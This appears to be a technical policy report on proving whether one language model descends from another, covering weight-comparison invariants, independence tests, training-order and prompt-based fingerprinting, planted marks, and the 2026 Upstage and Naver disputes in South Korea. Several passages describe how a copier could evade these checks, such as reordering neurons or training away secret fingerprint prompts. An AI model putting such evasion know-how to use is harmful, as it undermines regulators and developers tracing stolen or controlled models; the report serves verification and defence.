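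The simplest way to compare two lists of weights, a and b, is their cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ √(Σ aᵢ² × Σ bᵢ²).

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical weights and close to 0 for unrelated ones. For two lists of n random numbers centred on zero, it is typically about 1/√n in size. Two unrelated matrices with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns would have a cosine similarity of around 1/4,096, or 0.0002. Bin Adil and Aamir measured 0.998 between Mistral-7B and a four-bit copy of it, and 0.003 between the copy and an unrelated model of the same shape. Nous-Hermes, a light fine-tune of Llama 2, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent.

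### Why plain comparison fails

Anyone can rearrange a model's weights without changing its answers. For example, suppose a layer has one input, x, and two neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The layer then multiplies each neuron's result by an outgoing weight and adds the two products.

| Version | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output for x = 1 | Output for x = −1 |
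|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, −3 | 4, 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Neurons swapped | −3, 2 | 5, 4 | 8 | 15 |
| First neuron rescaled | 20, −3 | 0.4, 5 | 8 | 15 |

All three versions produce the same output, but the incoming weights of the original and the swapped version have a cosine similarity of −0.92. Each layer of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter model has 11,008 neurons of roughly this kind, and the number of ways to order them has almost 40,000 digits. When Thakur and Khoury shuffled the neurons in fine-tuned versions of four public models in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), the cosine similarity with the parent fell by more than 93% each time.

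The attention layers, which calculate how strongly each token should draw on the others, can also be rewritten. If x and y are the model's internal descriptions of two tokens, written as rows of numbers, the layer multiplies x by a matrix W_Q to get a "query" and y by W_K to get a "key". The score for the pair is x W_Q W_Kᵀ yᵀ, where ᵀ means swapping rows and columns. Now choose any invertible matrix R, and replace W_Q with W_Q R and W_K with W_K R⁻ᵀ (the inverse of R, transposed). The product is

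(W_Q R)(W_K R⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q R R⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ.

Both matrices may now look completely different, but their product hasn't changed. Most current models also rotate queries and keys according to each token's position, so only some choices of R preserve these models' answers, and all of those choices leave the product the same.

A reliable test therefore has to undo these rearrangements before comparing weights, or compare only quantities that they can't alter, which mathematicians call invariants.

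### Independence tests

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) treat descent as a statistical problem. They try to reject the null hypothesis that two models' weights are independent, as they are when each model starts training from its own random weights. Two models with different starting weights count as independent even if they are trained on identical data, and so do a teacher and a student trained from scratch.

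The test relies on the fact that a layer's neurons have no natural order. At the random start every order is equally likely, and ordinary training treats all the neurons alike. If models A and B are unrelated, a copy of A with its neurons reordered is just as likely to resemble B as A itself is. If B descends from A, though, B's neurons are still in A's order, and reordering A destroys the resemblance. The researchers make T reordered copies of A and calculate

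p = (1 + number of copies closer to B than A is) ÷ (T + 1).

The test used 99 reordered copies. In the comparison of Llama 2 with its fine-tune Vicuna 1.5, no copy was closer to the other model than the original was, so the p-value was 0.01. Vicuna 1.1 descends from the first Llama model, not Llama 2. Its comparison with Llama 2 gave a p-value of 0.63, meaning that about 62 of the 99 copies were closer than the original.

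With 99 copies, p can't go below 0.01, and reaching one in a billion would take about a billion copies, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. An algorithm pairs each neuron in A with one in B to maximize total similarity, and they check whether the paired neurons come in the same order in both models. For unrelated models the pairing is effectively a random shuffle, so they can calculate how likely a given degree of agreement is by chance. They then combine the results from all the layers.

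They tried this on 21 models with the 7-billion-parameter Llama architecture, which make 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 10⁻³⁰⁷, too small for the software to represent. One descendant, the mathematics model Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of training beyond Llama 2's. That is 37.5% of Llama 2's own total, close to the 40% in case C, the long continued training of L. Comparing outputs would have been misleading, because the next-token predictions of Code Llama, another descendant, differed more from Llama 2's than some unrelated models' predictions did.

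The p-value is valid if A's developer trained A in the ordinary way, whatever B's developer did. This would be useful in a dispute because L's developer could test a stranger's model without trusting the stranger, and the stranger would face a known risk of a false match. But the stranger could defeat the test by reordering a stolen model's neurons.

A second version of the test works even if someone has reordered a model's neurons. In Llama-style models, each neuron has two sets of incoming weights, and anyone who reorders one set has to reorder the other in the same way or the model breaks. Zhu and colleagues run text through both models and match the neurons of one with those of the other twice, once using each set of weights. If the models are related, the two matchings agree.

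This version has no mathematical guarantee, but its scores for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as genuine p-values would be. The scores for related pairs were again practically zero. The researchers also retrained Vicuna 1.5's neuron layers from scratch, one at a time, and could still match each retrained layer to Llama 2.

The second version can also compare single layers of models with different sizes. Meta has said it made the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B. Zhu and colleagues compared every layer of the small models with every layer of the large one and linked the pairs that scored below 0.0001. The links showed which of the large model's layers Meta had probably used for each layer of the small ones. They also identified the neurons Meta had probably kept when it cut each layer from 14,336 neurons to 8,192.

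They also found that StripedHyena-7B probably shares a token table and some attention matrices with Mistral-7B, although the two models have different architectures. A rule based on descent would need to specify whether a few borrowed parts count as descent.

### AWM

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, undo the rearrangement first and then use a comparison that rotation can't affect.

The researchers begin with the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each token in the model's vocabulary. Someone disguising a model can reorder the table's columns or flip their signs if they adjust the rest of the model to match, but they can't easily scramble the rows, because each row belongs to a particular token. Using the tokens both models share, the researchers calculate the cosine between every column in one table and every column in the other. They then find the one-to-one pairing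 with the highest total similarity, ignoring signs. This is the linear assignment problem, which standard algorithms solve exactly. The sign of each paired cosine shows whether someone flipped that column.

After applying the same reordering and sign changes to the query and key matrices, the researchers compare them by centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X and Y be the two models' query matrices for one layer, arranged so that their rows now correspond. K = XXᵀ is a table of how similar each row of X is to every other row of X, and L = YYᵀ is the same for Y. (This L is a matrix, not the listed model.) After centring both tables, so that every row and column averages zero,

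CKA(X, Y) = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ ÷ √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This is the cosine similarity of the two tables. If someone rotates X by a matrix R, K becomes XRRᵀXᵀ, which equals XXᵀ because RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Multiplying X by a constant doesn't change the similarity either, because the constant cancels from the fraction. AWM corrects the formula for a statistical bias and averages the results over all layers. If the models have different numbers of layers, it first finds the best way to pair the layers.

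Zeng and colleagues compared 60 pairs of related models with 90 unrelated pairs. The related pairs included ten for each of six kinds of modification: supervised fine-tuning, continued pre-training, reinforcement learning, pruning, adding images or sound, and converting a model into several "experts" that share the work. The unrelated pairs had an average similarity below 0.5% and a maximum of 1.5%, and every related pair scored higher. REEF, an earlier method that compares models' internal activity on the same text, gave some unrelated pairs similarity scores above 95%.

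The hardest case was a 1-billion-parameter model that Meta had pruned from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The pair's similarity was only about 3.8%, which Zeng and colleagues report is 12 standard deviations above the average unrelated pair. Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developer had trained on 5.5 trillion further tokens, scored about 38%. A different set of unrelated models might include a pair above 3.8%, but probably not one near 38%.

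### GhostSpec

*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares invariants directly. Its method, GhostSpec, uses the attention product W_Q W_Kᵀ and a similar product of the layer's other two matrices, which determine what information passes from one token to another.

GhostSpec calculates the singular values of each matrix product. A matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and the singular values are those amounts in order of size. For example, a matrix that triples lengths in one direction and leaves lengths at right angles to it unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1. Rotating the result doesn't change them. Fine-tuning mostly affects the small singular values, so GhostSpec keeps the large ones, rescales them to run from 0 to 1, and takes the average squared difference between the two models. If one model has more layers, an alignment algorithm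 finds the best match between the two sets of layers and adds a penalty for each layer it skips.

GhostSpec needs the matrix products to recognize a disguised model. When Wang and colleagues disguised a fine-tune of Llama 2 by scaling and reordering its weights, GhostSpec still gave a similarity of 0.976. Comparing the singular values of the four separate matrices gave only 0.26.

On 63 pairs built around Llama 2 and Mistral-7B, the main version of GhostSpec had an F1 score of 0.987, where

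F1 = 2 × correct matches ÷ (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches).

With 63 pairs, that score requires 37 correct matches and one error. But the researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best F1 on those same pairs, which inflates the score. They then applied the same cut-off to 12 new pairs with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters and classified all of them correctly. A second version of GhostSpec, which compares how the singular values change from layer to layer, came close to a false match. It gave the unrelated model MiniMA-3B a score of 0.6097, just below the cut-off of 0.61.

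### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury also use a product that rearrangement can't change, but they take it from the neurons instead of the attention layers. Let W_in hold a layer's incoming weights and W_out its outgoing weights. Their product, M = W_out W_in, is easy to calculate for the two-neuron example:

- Original: 4 × 2 + 5 × (−3) = −7
- Neurons swapped: 5 × (−3) + 4 × 2 = −7
- First neuron rescaled: 0.4 × 20 + 5 × (−3) = −7.

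In a real model M is a large square matrix, with d rows and d columns. Comparing these matrices directly would exaggerate how closely models are related, because of a feature that nearly all modern language models share. Each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it (a "residual" connection), and training such layers gives M an unusually strong diagonal, whatever the random start. Thakur and Khoury remove this common part:

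M′ = M − (trace(M) ÷ d) × I,

where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. What remains is the "centred residual signature". The lineage score is the cosine between the two models' signatures, averaged over matching layers. In small GPT-2 models, centring reduced the similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

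These small models, with about 30 million parameters each, gave the following scores:

| Relation to the original | Pairs | Average score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantised | 6 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned with a LoRA correction | 3 | 0.998 | 0.996 |
| Trained further on the same kind of text | 3 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| Pruned by 30–70% | 9 | 0.937 | 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 3 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
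| Independently trained | 21 | 0.003 | 0.000 |

The distilled students, which started from fresh weights, were no more similar to their teachers than unrelated models were. This was a weak test, because distillation had raised the students' agreement with their teachers' predictions by only 1.4 percentage points. Still, there is little reason to expect that closer imitation would make the weights more similar, since copying a teacher's answers doesn't recreate its random initial weights. Case D, the small student of L, should therefore appear unrelated to L.

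The method also separated all 52 pairs in a benchmark of even smaller networks. Among full-sized models, Thakur and Khoury compared Llama 2 with three descendants and seven unrelated models of the same shape. Two of the descendants scored above 0.99. The third, Code Llama, scored only 0.336 after about 500 billion tokens of further training, but this was still far above the highest score for an unrelated model, which was 0.0004 according to their results table (their text gives a lower figure).

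This method works only when both models have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so it could not have traced the small Llama 3.2 models to their parent.

### Which model came first?

All four methods give the same result if the two models are swapped, so a match between L and another model has at least three possible explanations. The other model may descend from L, L may descend from it, or both may descend from a third model. If L's developer built L on someone else's unlisted open model, every other fine-tune of that open model would match L, although none of them contains anything L's developer added.

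In *Witness Overlap*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a third model from the same family, the "witness", to work out which of two related models is the parent. Imagine the models as points on a map, with the parent at (0, 0), its fine-tune at (1, 0) and the witness, another fine-tune, at (0, 1). From the parent, the directions to the other two models are at right angles, which gives a cosine of 0. From the first fine-tune, the directions to the parent and the witness are only 45 degrees apart, which gives a cosine of 0.71, because reaching either one involves undoing the first model's fine-tuning. The model with the lower cosine is therefore probably the parent.

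Real fine-tunes behave much like this, since separate training runs tend to push the weights in nearly unrelated directions. In 176 language models from 16 families, the average cosine was 0.02 when measured from the parent and 0.55 when measured from the child. Using one witness identified the parent correctly 95.3% of the time, and averaging over all available witnesses raised this to 99.4%. Most errors occurred when the child had changed much less than the witness, or when both had changed in similar ways.

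The test was weaker at telling a parent and child from two siblings, getting this right about 82% of the time, averaged over the two kinds of pair. The test's developers took the true family trees from the models' public descriptions, some of which may be wrong, and did not test it against deliberate tampering. The order of publication would often settle the question more simply, but a developer may have kept a model private for months before releasing it.

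### What went into a merge?

Bin Adil and Aamir's modelDNA can estimate which models went into a merged model from a small sample of its weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes. It samples the same positions in every model, so if a merged model is a weighted average of its parents, its sample is the same weighted average of their samples.

Fitting the proportions directly doesn't work, because the parents' weights are almost parallel. modelDNA requires the proportions to add up to 1 and subtracts the shared base from everything, which leaves only the changes that fine-tuning made. For case E, the average of L and B, the calculation is

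E − L = ½ × (B − L),

so the fit should give B a share of one half.

The developers tested the method on merged models with published recipes. For Monarch-7B, the published proportions of its three parents were 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It still labelled the result ambiguous, partly because fine-tuning had changed two of the parents in almost the same way.

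The user has to supply the list of possible parents. When the developers left out the true parent of a related model, AlphaMonarch-7B, the fit assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent. An inspector who didn't know about an unpublished parent could make the same mistake.

modelDNA also tests for ordinary descent, and made no errors on 13 related and 107 unrelated pairs. At four bits or fewer, though, it can't reliably distinguish a quantised copy from a light fine-tune. An inspector might therefore establish that a model comes from L without knowing whether it is case A or a quantised version of case B.

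### Can a model be traced to its random start?

*SeedPrints* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that even an untrained model, given random input, gives some tokens higher scores than others, and that which tokens it favours depends on the seed used to generate its starting weights. The researchers feed the same random inputs to two models and pick out the outputs that both tend to score lowest. They then check whether the two models' scores for each of those outputs rise and fall together from one input to the next.

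Training nearly erases this pattern. In one example, the correlation between a trained model and its own starting point was only about 0.006, but 10,000 inputs were enough to distinguish that from chance. The researchers also trained four small models on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed. Each finished model matched its own starting point, and none of the mismatched pairs they tested did.

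SeedPrints also matched a small model to its original after further training on computer code, when four older methods failed. Its signal weakens with heavy retraining. The p-value was about 10⁻⁹⁶ for a descendant of Llama 2 with 370 million tokens of further training. It was 0.0005 after 48 billion tokens, and 0.002 for Code Llama, after 500 billion. The researchers count anything below 0.01 as a match, so somewhat longer retraining might have made the test miss the relationship.

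On a public benchmark of 58 models, SeedPrints also matched distilled models to their sources. The benchmark counts distillation as a form of derivation, and its distilled models presumably started from their sources' weights, so this result probably doesn't contradict Thakur and Khoury's. A student like D, which started from its own random weights, should not match its teacher.

### How far can the results be trusted?

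There is good evidence that these methods work on ordinary public models. Several research groups used different parts of the weights and reached the same conclusion. But they often tested the same models, and Llama 2 appears in nearly every test, so their results are less independent than the number of papers suggests.

L, with a trillion parameters, is also about fourteen times the size of the largest models in the tests, which had about 70 billion. Size alone probably makes matching easier, because chance similarities shrink as the number of weights grows. Unfamiliar architectures are a bigger concern. modelDNA found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer had expanded a 32-layer model to 48 layers. AWM and GhostSpec can handle added or missing layers, but someone might have to adapt the method for each new design.

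In the cases tested so far, heavy retraining weakens the signal but does not remove it. Llemma's result suggests that C would still match L. There is less evidence for a model like Composer 2, since most of its training came after Cursor took over the original model.

The most important gap in the evidence concerns owners who try to hide descent. Most of the tests used models whose makers had openly named the parent. The researchers also tried simple disguises, and their methods still worked against the ones they were designed to handle. But Zhu and colleagues found ways to evade an earlier method that its developers had considered robust, and Bin Adil and Aamir warn that other researchers have since defeated more methods. In Thakur and Khoury's experiment on very small networks, an attacker could lower a descendant's score to the level of unrelated models with a 1.5% loss in performance.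 Wang and colleagues found it difficult to change a 1-billion-parameter model's singular values much without damaging the model, but they tried only one strategy.

An inspector should therefore use several methods that examine different parts of the weights. A model whose raw weights look unrelated to L's, but whose invariants match, would be especially suspicious, because ordinary training wouldn't produce that combination. Failing to find a match is much weaker evidence, because it can't rule out descent if the owner had the skill and motive to hide it.

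#### False alarms

Even a small error rate produces many false matches when a regulator screens many models. Suppose a test has a 1% false positive rate, the rate implied by SeedPrints' cut-off of 0.01. If a regulator uses it to compare L with 10,000 unrelated models, it will flag about 100 of them. If the collection also contains 20 real descendants of L and the test finds them all, it will flag about 120 models, and five out of six will be unrelated to L. Checking the same collection against 50 listed models would produce about 5,000 false matches.

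A perfect score on a small test doesn't rule out an error rate of this size. If a method makes no mistakes on n unrelated pairs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false positive rate is about 3/n. That is 3.3% for AWM's 90 unrelated pairs and 2.8% for modelDNA's 107. The real uncertainty is greater because the pairs overlap, with AWM's 90 drawn from just 20 models.

Thakur and Khoury's method has a stricter limit. It counts a model as a match when it scores higher than every unrelated model in a comparison group, so with n unrelated models the p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). They compared against seven unrelated models with the same architecture as Llama 2, so their p-value can't be lower than 1/8, however large the gap in scores. A p-value of 1% would require 99 independently trained models with the same architecture as L, and there may not be any.

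Zhu and colleagues' first test avoids this problem because the reordered copies serve as the comparison group, and software can make as many as the test needs. With a cut-off of one in a billion, a regulator could screen all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face and expect about 0.003 false matches, if the test's assumptions held. It is therefore the best choice for a first accusation. But it misses models whose owners have reordered the neurons, so a regulator would still need the other methods to look for those, and should treat matches from those methods as reasons to investigate.

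### What a match proves

A convincing match proves that two models share weights, or that both descend from the same earlier weights. It is strong evidence against a developer's claim to have trained a model from scratch.

The similarity score is weak evidence of what a model can do. A version of L pruned to sort emails may clearly match L and be harmless, while B may score 0.99 and no longer refuse dangerous requests. D might score zero and still have the skill that got L listed.

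A match doesn't settle legal status either, and Thakur and Khoury say their score is not a legal determination. Depending on the law, the same match between B and L could subject B to controls or leave its maker with no duties. An authority would also have to show who made the changes and, under some rules, how much compute they used, and comparing weights can't establish either.

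## How is descent shown when the weights are closed or the developer denies it?

An investigator who cannot see a suspect model's weights can test for descent by sending it many questions, if the original model's developer cooperates. Such tests have worked well on small open models. Distillation is harder to prove, and the best evidence is often the original developer's record of who collected its model's answers. When a South Korean ministry had to decide which models were home-grown, an admission mattered more than any similarity score.

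### The order of the training data

Language models remember text they saw late in training slightly better than text they saw early. Developers normally shuffle their training data, so the order is random, and an unrelated model would match it only by chance, even if it had trained on the same documents. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turned this into a test. (A palimpsest is a parchment that still shows traces of earlier writing under the newer text.)

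The tester takes a random sample of n passages from the original model's training data and notes when the original model saw each one. The next step is to measure how probable the suspect model finds each passage. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so the tester divides this probability by the one that an unrelated reference model gives. The tester then ranks the passages by this ratio and by training order, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

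ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where dᵢ is the difference between passage i's two ranks. If the models are unrelated, ρ should be close to zero, and the quantity

t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

follows a known distribution, which gives an exact p-value.

The correlation, ρ, is usually between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many passages. If ρ is 0.01, 10,000 passages give a t-statistic of about 1, and an unrelated model would score at least that high about 16% of the time. With a million passages, t is about 10, and that probability falls to around 10⁻²³.

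Kuditipudi and colleagues tried the test on 41 fine-tunes of Pythia and OLMo, two families of open models whose training order is public. They used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for Pythia and at least a million for OLMo. The p-value was below 10⁻⁴ for 38 of the 41, and usually far below. The three exceptions were small models that fine-tuning had made much worse at predicting ordinary text. Six unrelated models all had p-values above 0.1. The test also suggested that one Pythia model popular with researchers had been trained on a different dataset from the one its documentation lists.

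The signal survives extensive further training. After its training had doubled in length, one Pythia model still matched its earlier checkpoint, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁶. C has 40% more training than L, so it should be detectable if models of L's size behave similarly. Unlike most comparisons of weights, the test also shows which model came first, because L's training order can leave a trace in L's descendants but not in its ancestors or in models that split off before L's developer began that training.

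If a service returns only text, the tester can ask it to continue each passage and check whether the next token is right. This test gave a p-value of 0.00016 for an OLMo model, using one attempt at each of 3 million passages. But a chat product may not continue raw text faithfully, and a company under suspicion could limit how many questions the tester can ask.

L's developer would also have to disclose its training data in the order it was used, which many companies would resist for commercial or copyright reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing only part of it, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. A dishonest developer could rank its documents by how well the suspect model predicts them, then present that ranking as its training order. To rule this out, L's developer would have to lodge a record of the order before the dispute began.

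#### When there is only text

An investigator may have only text, such as posts from a social media account. One version of the test counts the phrases that the text shares with each batch of training data. It needed several hundred thousand tokens to give consistently useful results, even when the model had not been modified.

Another version needs only a few hundred tokens but is expensive. The original developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times, shuffling the data differently each time, and checks whether the text is more probable under the real model than under these copies. With 640 tokens from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, the median p-value was about 0.001. Repeating the last 1% of L's training would take 3 × 10^24 FLOP per copy, or about $3 million at the price used earlier for American rules. In experiments on very small models, the test also stopped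 working after fine-tuning on about 1% as much data as the original training used.

### Characteristic answers

*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMPrint, which tests for descent using odd prompts that a model and its descendants tend to answer in the same way. The method doesn't need the training data.

The original developer picks about 300 pairs of tokens. For each pair, software searches for a string of characters to add to the instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", so that the model slightly prefers one token to the other. If g is the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens, the software tries to minimise

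loss = −ln(1 ÷ (1 + e^(−g))) + α|g| + β × penalty.

The first term rewards a preference for the chosen token, and the second keeps that preference weak. The penalty applies when the rest of the vocabulary becomes more likely than the chosen token, and α and β set the weight of each part. The resulting prompt leaves the model close to switching its preference. Fine-tuning usually changes a model too little to reverse most of the 300 preferences, but there is no reason to expect an unrelated model to share them.

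The tester gives the same prompts to the suspect model and counts how many of its preferences match the original's. The tester sets the cut-off using models known to be unrelated to the original. Suppose their preferences match the original's on 55% of the pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A cut-off three standard deviations above the average would be 70%, or 210 of the 300 pairs.

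Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on nearly 700 fine-tuned or quantised versions of five open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Using text answers alone, it identified 81% to 98% of the true descendants, depending on the original model and the kind of modification. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. Two older methods, tried on versions of Llama 3, wrongly matched 8% to 59%. Even LLMPrint's error rate is too high for mass screening, so a match should only prompt an investigation.

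LLMPrint depends on keeping its prompts and token pairs secret, because someone who has them can train a model to reverse the preferences and escape detection completely. If L's developer published its prompts to prove a case, the next copier could use them to evade the test. The developer could instead prepare several sets and reveal one at a time, or give the prompts to a court in confidence.

### Marks planted before release

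A developer can also plant a mark in a model before releasing it. Some marks work through the model's answers. For example, the developer can make the model memorise a secret random string. Other marks are in the weights. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) proposes marks of this kind for models that pass through several developers' hands.

In LineageMark, a secret key selects groups of weights and determines whether each weight is added to or subtracted from its group's total. The sign of that total stores one bit. Suppose a group contains the weights 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, and the key gives them the signs +, −, − and +. The total is 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.1. To store a 1 securely, the developer wants a total of at least 0.5, so it moves each weight by 0.1 in the direction of its sign. The weights become 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, and the total rises to 0.5. To change the bit, later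 fine-tuning would have to shift the whole group in a particular direction. Real groups are spread over many matrices, and the software stores several copies of each bit.

The experiments used models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The researchers planted a 32-bit mark, fine-tuned the model on new data and planted another, repeating this until the model contained four marks. They could read all four without errors after three rounds of full fine-tuning. Four-bit quantisation left more than 90% of each mark's bits correct, and randomly deleting 60% of the weights left at least 84% correct. Fine-tuning with an extremely high learning rate reduced the share of correct bits to 78%.

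Zhang and colleagues accept a claim if at least 75% of the bits match. One of 200 attempts with wrong keys passed, which is close to the rate expected by chance, since a random 32-bit string has a 0.35% probability of matching at least 24 bits. Someone who tried a few hundred keys could therefore expect to find one that seemed to prove a false claim, so developers would need to register keys and marks in advance. Longer marks would also help, and the method could store a 512-bit mark.

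A mark shows only that its owner once held the weights or an ancestor of them. Anyone who downloads L could add their own mark and then claim to have contributed. A developer can't add a mark to copies of L that other people already have.

| Method | Needed from the original developer | Needed from the suspect | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-order test | Training data in order | Probabilities or answers for tens of millions of tokens | About $179 in usage fees, at a small OpenAI model's May 2025 prices |
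| LLMPrint | Full weights | 30,000 one-token answers, or 300 if the service reveals probabilities | 60 chip-hours once, then 28 minutes per test, or 14 seconds with probabilities |
| LineageMark | A mark planted before release | Full weights | 12 minutes to prepare a 1.3-billion-parameter model and under a minute to read a mark |

None of these costs would deter a regulator. The access requirements matter more, because LineageMark doesn't work on a model that its owner offers only as an online service, and the other two methods can't begin without L's developer.

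### Evidence of distillation

Similar answers don't prove distillation, because two models can answer alike after learning from the same public data. Kuditipudi and colleagues demonstrated this with two Pythia models trained separately on nearly the same text. Under an earlier method for comparing outputs, the two models had a similarity of 0.798, higher than the 0.771 between one of them and its own fine-tune. With that method's usual comparison models, the p-value for this pair would have been about 0.00001, which would look like strong evidence of descent even though neither model descends from the other.

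Similar style is even weaker evidence. Developers collect many of the same web pages and may buy examples from the same vendors. A model that calls itself Claude may have learned to do so from conversations that people posted online. For style to be persuasive, an accuser would have to compare the suspect with other models trained on similar data at about the same time, and show that the suspect resembles the alleged teacher more than they do. Suitable models for that comparison may not exist.

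Developers can make a teacher model's answers easier to trace. Zhang and colleagues mention research on "radioactive" training data, which leaves a detectable trace in models that learn from it. One way to create it is to split the vocabulary in half at each step with a secret key and make the teacher choose slightly more often from the favoured half. If ordinary text uses favoured tokens 50% of the time and a student uses them 51% of the time, the difference over a million tokens would be 20 standard deviations. A distiller could weaken the trace by having another model paraphrase the answers. The trace also wouldn't show whether a company bought L's answers or collected them innocently from the web.

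The training-order test might also work on distilled models, though Kuditipudi and colleagues did not try this. Text written by a model carries a faint trace of that model's training order, so D, which learned from a trillion tokens of L's text, might carry an even fainter one. If it does, a positive result would show that D is not independent of L's training, but not whether the connection came through weights or text.

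For now, the most direct evidence is usually in the teacher's usage records, which were the basis for Anthropic's accusations in 2026. Such records can show that someone collected millions of answers in a pattern that suits training, but not what the collector did with them. To establish that, an investigator would need the suspect's training data, a witness or an admission.

### What records could add

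Good records would settle many of these questions more cheaply than a test, especially if developers lodged them with someone else before any dispute.

A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so hashes can identify exact copies of L but not A, its quantised copy, or B, its fine-tune. They are more useful for establishing dates. L's developer can lodge a hash of the weights with a regulator, without revealing the weights, and later prove that it had them on that date. It could do the same for its training order, its secret prompts and the key to a planted mark.

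A developer that says it started from scratch can support the claim with a training log, which contains the weights saved at regular intervals and the data used between them. An inspector repeats a few randomly chosen intervals and checks whether the results agree with the saved weights. Repeating 0.01% of L's training would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about $30,000 at the price used earlier. If the saved weights lead back to someone else's finished model instead of random numbers, the developer did not start from scratch.

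A developer's declaration is the easiest record of a model's descent to obtain. Cursor acknowledged that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which settled where the model came from without any test of its weights. Cursor also estimated how much compute it had added, which no test of the weights could have shown, although outsiders had to trust Cursor's figure. Even a false declaration would give an inspector a definite claim to check.

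If the two companies won't show each other their models, a third party could compare them and disclose only the result. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which the accuser gives its model and supporting evidence to a trusted authority, which obtains the suspect model through a legal complaint. The evidence includes the random initial weights of the accuser's model, which someone who had stolen only the finished model wouldn't have.

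Shang and colleagues also plan for false accusations. A company might falsely claim that its own model is the parent of a successful one, or that a grandparent is the parent. They therefore want the platforms that host models to hold the supporting evidence, so that claimants can't alter it later.

The authority would have to be very secure, since it would hold two valuable models. It would also have to check that the weights it received were the ones the company was using. It could do this by giving the same prompts to the submitted model and the one in use, without warning the company, and comparing the answers.

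### The claim against Upstage

South Korea's science ministry had to make such judgements in January 2026, while running a contest to develop large models domestically. The contest had a budget of 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion), according to Newsspace (2026), and aimed for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. Five groups had entered, and the first elimination was due on 15 January.

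One entrant was Upstage, whose Solar Open 100B has 102 billion parameters. Digital Today's *Upstage unveils in-house LLM Solar Open 100B as open source* reports that Upstage said it built the model "from scratch", from data preparation to training. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of another Korean company, Sionic AI, published an analysis suggesting that the model was a fine-tune of GLM-4.5-Air, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

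The evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale the signals inside each layer and make up a tiny share of a model's weights. KoreaTechDesk reports a cosine similarity of 96.8%, while Sionic's own later account gives 0.99. Either figure seems conclusive if unrelated models score close to zero on these weights, as they do on most others.

LayerNorm weights are different because they are mostly positive and close to each other in size. Suppose that in two unrelated models they average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Their expected cosine similarity is roughly

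mean² ÷ (mean² + variance) = 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0025) = 0.99.

With a standard deviation of 0.09, the expected similarity between unrelated models would be 0.97. Both reported figures could therefore occur without shared ancestry. Subtracting the average from each set of weights before comparing them would lower the expected similarity to about zero.

Sionic AI itself later made essentially this point in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which explains that the shared average can inflate the similarity and that a score of 0.99 means little without comparing other pairs of models. The original analysis did not include that comparison.

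Upstage answered the accusation at a public verification meeting in Seoul. Its chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, also denied a separate claim that the company had taken another model's source code and manipulated the licence. According to Digital Today, Kim said that Upstage had used parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase to make its model easier to run, as the licence allowed, and had since corrected the attribution. A developer can use someone else's code to run a model and still have trained its weights from scratch, so even a proven licence breach would have been weak evidence of descent.

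The ministry let Upstage through on 15 January. It presumably did not accept Sionic's claim, since it eliminated another entrant in the same round for lack of independence, but the decision was not a published finding on the claim. Upstage also survived the next cut in August, with LG AI Research and SK Telecom, as Lee (2026) reports in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*.

### Naver's borrowed vision encoder

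Naver Cloud, part of the South Korean search company Naver, was the entrant that failed on independence. Its model, HyperCLOVA X Seed 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns an image into numbers a language model can work with.

Digital Today's *Naver Cloud not reviewing second bid for national AI project* reports that Naver acknowledged borrowing one part of its model after critics pointed out the similarity. Nobody therefore had to prove the borrowing, and the dispute was about whether the model still counted as independent.

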